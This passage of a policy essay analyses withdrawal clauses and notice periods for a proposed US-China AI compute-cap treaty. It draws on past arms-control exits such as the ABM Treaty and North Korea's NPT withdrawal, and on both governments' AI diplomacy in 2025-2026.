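A withdrawal clause eases both problems by shortening the commitment, but it weakens enforcement. Finke cites *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) for a full discussion of withdrawal terms as an incentive to join a treaty. A government that expects to revise its view of AI within a few years has a reason to want such terms.

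A state can sometimes leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it may do so if all the parties consent, if they originally intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, under strict conditions. Finke thinks one likely case would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A state and its rivals could easily disagree about whether that had happened.

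Domestic law can make leaving easier than joining. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Congress can try to prevent this, as it did in 2023 with a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without congressional approval. A similar law for an AI treaty would make an American promise to stay in it more believable, but it would also give senators another reason to oppose joining.

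### How states have left arms-control treaties

Most of the treaties in Finke's survey let a member leave for its own reasons. Several require the member to cite "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests, but the member itself judges whether they have occurred.

| Treaty | Notice period | Who has used the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, after a minimum term | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
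| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Nobody, but the treaty expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year, and longer for a state at war | Nobody |

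**The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** is the closest parallel to a cap with two veto holders. It limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and had no end date. By the late 1990s, the United States wanted a larger defence against countries such as North Korea. Changing the treaty required Russia's consent, and Russia refused. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from protecting its people against terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended six months later.

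Russia's veto had therefore kept the restriction in place only until the United States was willing to leave. At first, the United States lost little by withdrawing. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect. In 2018, Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. Some of the harm from leaving a treaty may thus come long after the government that chose to leave has gone.

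The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, it revived the notice and said it needed to wait only one more day. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still regards North Korea as violating the treaty.

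This legal argument has had little effect on North Korea's weapons programme. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. As with snapback, a state that rejects a restriction can act on its own reading of the rules if other states cannot force it to comply.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's withdrawal. It has about 190 members, and no other state has left. The remaining members could keep their commitments because they still had most of the treaty's benefits even with one small, poor state holding nuclear weapons. But if the United States or China left a compute cap, the other would probably stop obeying it, so either could end the cap for both. The Washington Naval Treaty explicitly allowed this, since notice from one major power ended the limits on every member's warships.

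**New START** limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia kept them from resuming when it suspended its participation in 2023, although it promised to respect the numerical limits. The two countries had already used the treaty's only extension, so keeping the limits legally binding after it expired in February 2026 would have required negotiating a new treaty and holding another vote in the US Senate. Because the treaty expired, neither government had to give notice of withdrawal and face the diplomatic consequences.

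### Why Finke recommends four months

Finke would let a member leave an AI agreement after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. His example is an outsider that had been far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would then need to be free of the cap soon enough to stay ahead.

He bases the notice period on construction times. The fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt frontier data centre takes twelve months, but developers completed one frontier facility in about four. A longer notice period could leave members waiting while the outsider finished a training run.

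Four months is a fairly short notice period. By Finke's calculation, only about 28% of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed had notice periods of four months or less. In the example above, four months was also too short to stop State B from leaving for its own advantage. A longer notice period is a better deterrent to members who would leave to get ahead, but it serves members worse when they face an outside rival. An agreement could require four months' notice if inspectors or an independent panel confirm that an outsider is building, and a year or more otherwise.

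The calculation also depends on the cap. Finke assumes a limit close to what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a far lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Fewer than 100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without losses, could complete a run of that size in four months. An outsider would not need to build a large data centre, so members might get little warning. Finke acknowledges that construction could become faster, especially if the cap restricts smaller facilities, and that reliable monitoring of chips outside the agreement would change the calculation.

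A notice period also protects the remaining members only if they can use the time. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the best American ones. If the United States gave notice and neither country could train larger models until the notice period ended, Chinese companies could acquire chips and prepare, but they might still be months behind when the cap ended.

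Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the disputes over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the relative success of the naval treaty, which held members to a long minimum term. But without the clause, either great power might refuse to sign.

### Where Washington stands

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He objected again to global governance of AI at a summit on the technology in New Delhi in February 2026.

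The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump mentioned possible joint "guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was to represent the country in the dialogue, described a protocol of best practices that would keep advanced models away from "non-state actors" such as criminal and terrorist groups.

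This aim is much narrower than limiting what the two countries themselves train. Bessent also said the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead, and that keeping its lead was of the utmost importance. He wanted to build American practices and values into AI rules and then spread them to the rest of the world.

Ten days after the visit, neither government had fully disclosed the dialogue's agenda or arrangements, and by December the talks had produced no binding limit on training. In an earlier dialogue, officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the second round never took place after Trump returned to office in 2025. The two countries had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

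American chip policy is also far from a low compute cap. According to Fudan University, the US Commerce Department had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies by the time of the summit, up to 75,000 chips each. An H200 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one company's full allowance could in principle reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours. Nvidia had not delivered any of these chips by late May, partly because Beijing was wary of the American conditions.

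### Beijing and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China prefers to work through the UN and through a new body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The organization is based in Shanghai, and its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The United States was not among the first 29 signatories, which included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

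China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization now had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). The ministry stressed practical help for developing countries.

The founding agreement contains rules on decision-making and membership, according to another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026). But neither that report nor the foreign ministry's account of the signing specifies what majority a decision needs, whether any member has a veto, or how a member can leave.

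Those rules matter little while the organisation has no restrictions to impose. Its main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). 孙 and 周 describe it as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and say membership will not bring "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development. That wording leaves room for necessary restrictions, and if members proposed one, the unpublicised voting rule would determine who could block it.

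### Which default each government might accept

None of these official statements deals with the default for a compute cap, so any view of what the two governments would accept is an inference.

The United States would probably insist on a permissive default for its own training runs, because it leads in AI, wants to keep leading, and has objected to international control in principle. With a permissive default, it could use its veto to block any new restriction on American companies. It might accept restrictive defaults that mainly bind others. Its export controls already work this way, since Chinese companies cannot buy certain chips unless the US government approves the sale.

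China's position is harder to judge. Its assurance about unnecessary restrictions suggests that it would favor a permissive default for its own companies too. But it might prefer a restrictive default that bound both countries equally, because a cap could stop the United States from pulling further ahead. China would probably resist any system in which American officials could withhold permission. Fudan University considers China unlikely to accept conditional approval of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access, or to build critical computing systems on foreign supplies that it regards as insecure. The same concern would apply to chips that stop working without an American signature, or training runs that need an American inspector's approval.

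China's support for the UN does not show which voting rule it wants for an AI agency, because UN bodies vote under different rules. In the Security Council, China could veto a new restriction or the repeal of an old one. In the General Assembly, it has one of 193 votes, but losing a vote there would carry little risk because resolutions are generally not binding.

Both governments might accept a restrictive default on giving dangerous models to criminal or terrorist groups, since neither would lose much by it. For training, the easiest agreement to imagine is a high cap with an early end date or a short notice period for withdrawal. A lasting cap would be more plausible if both governments came to fear AI as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, which Finke assumes. In the inequality, that fear increases what a state would lose by leaving, because it would have to live with the race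 that follows.

The United States and China would probably still disagree about the notice period. While the United States leads in AI, it has more reason to want a quick exit, and China has more reason to want time to prepare.
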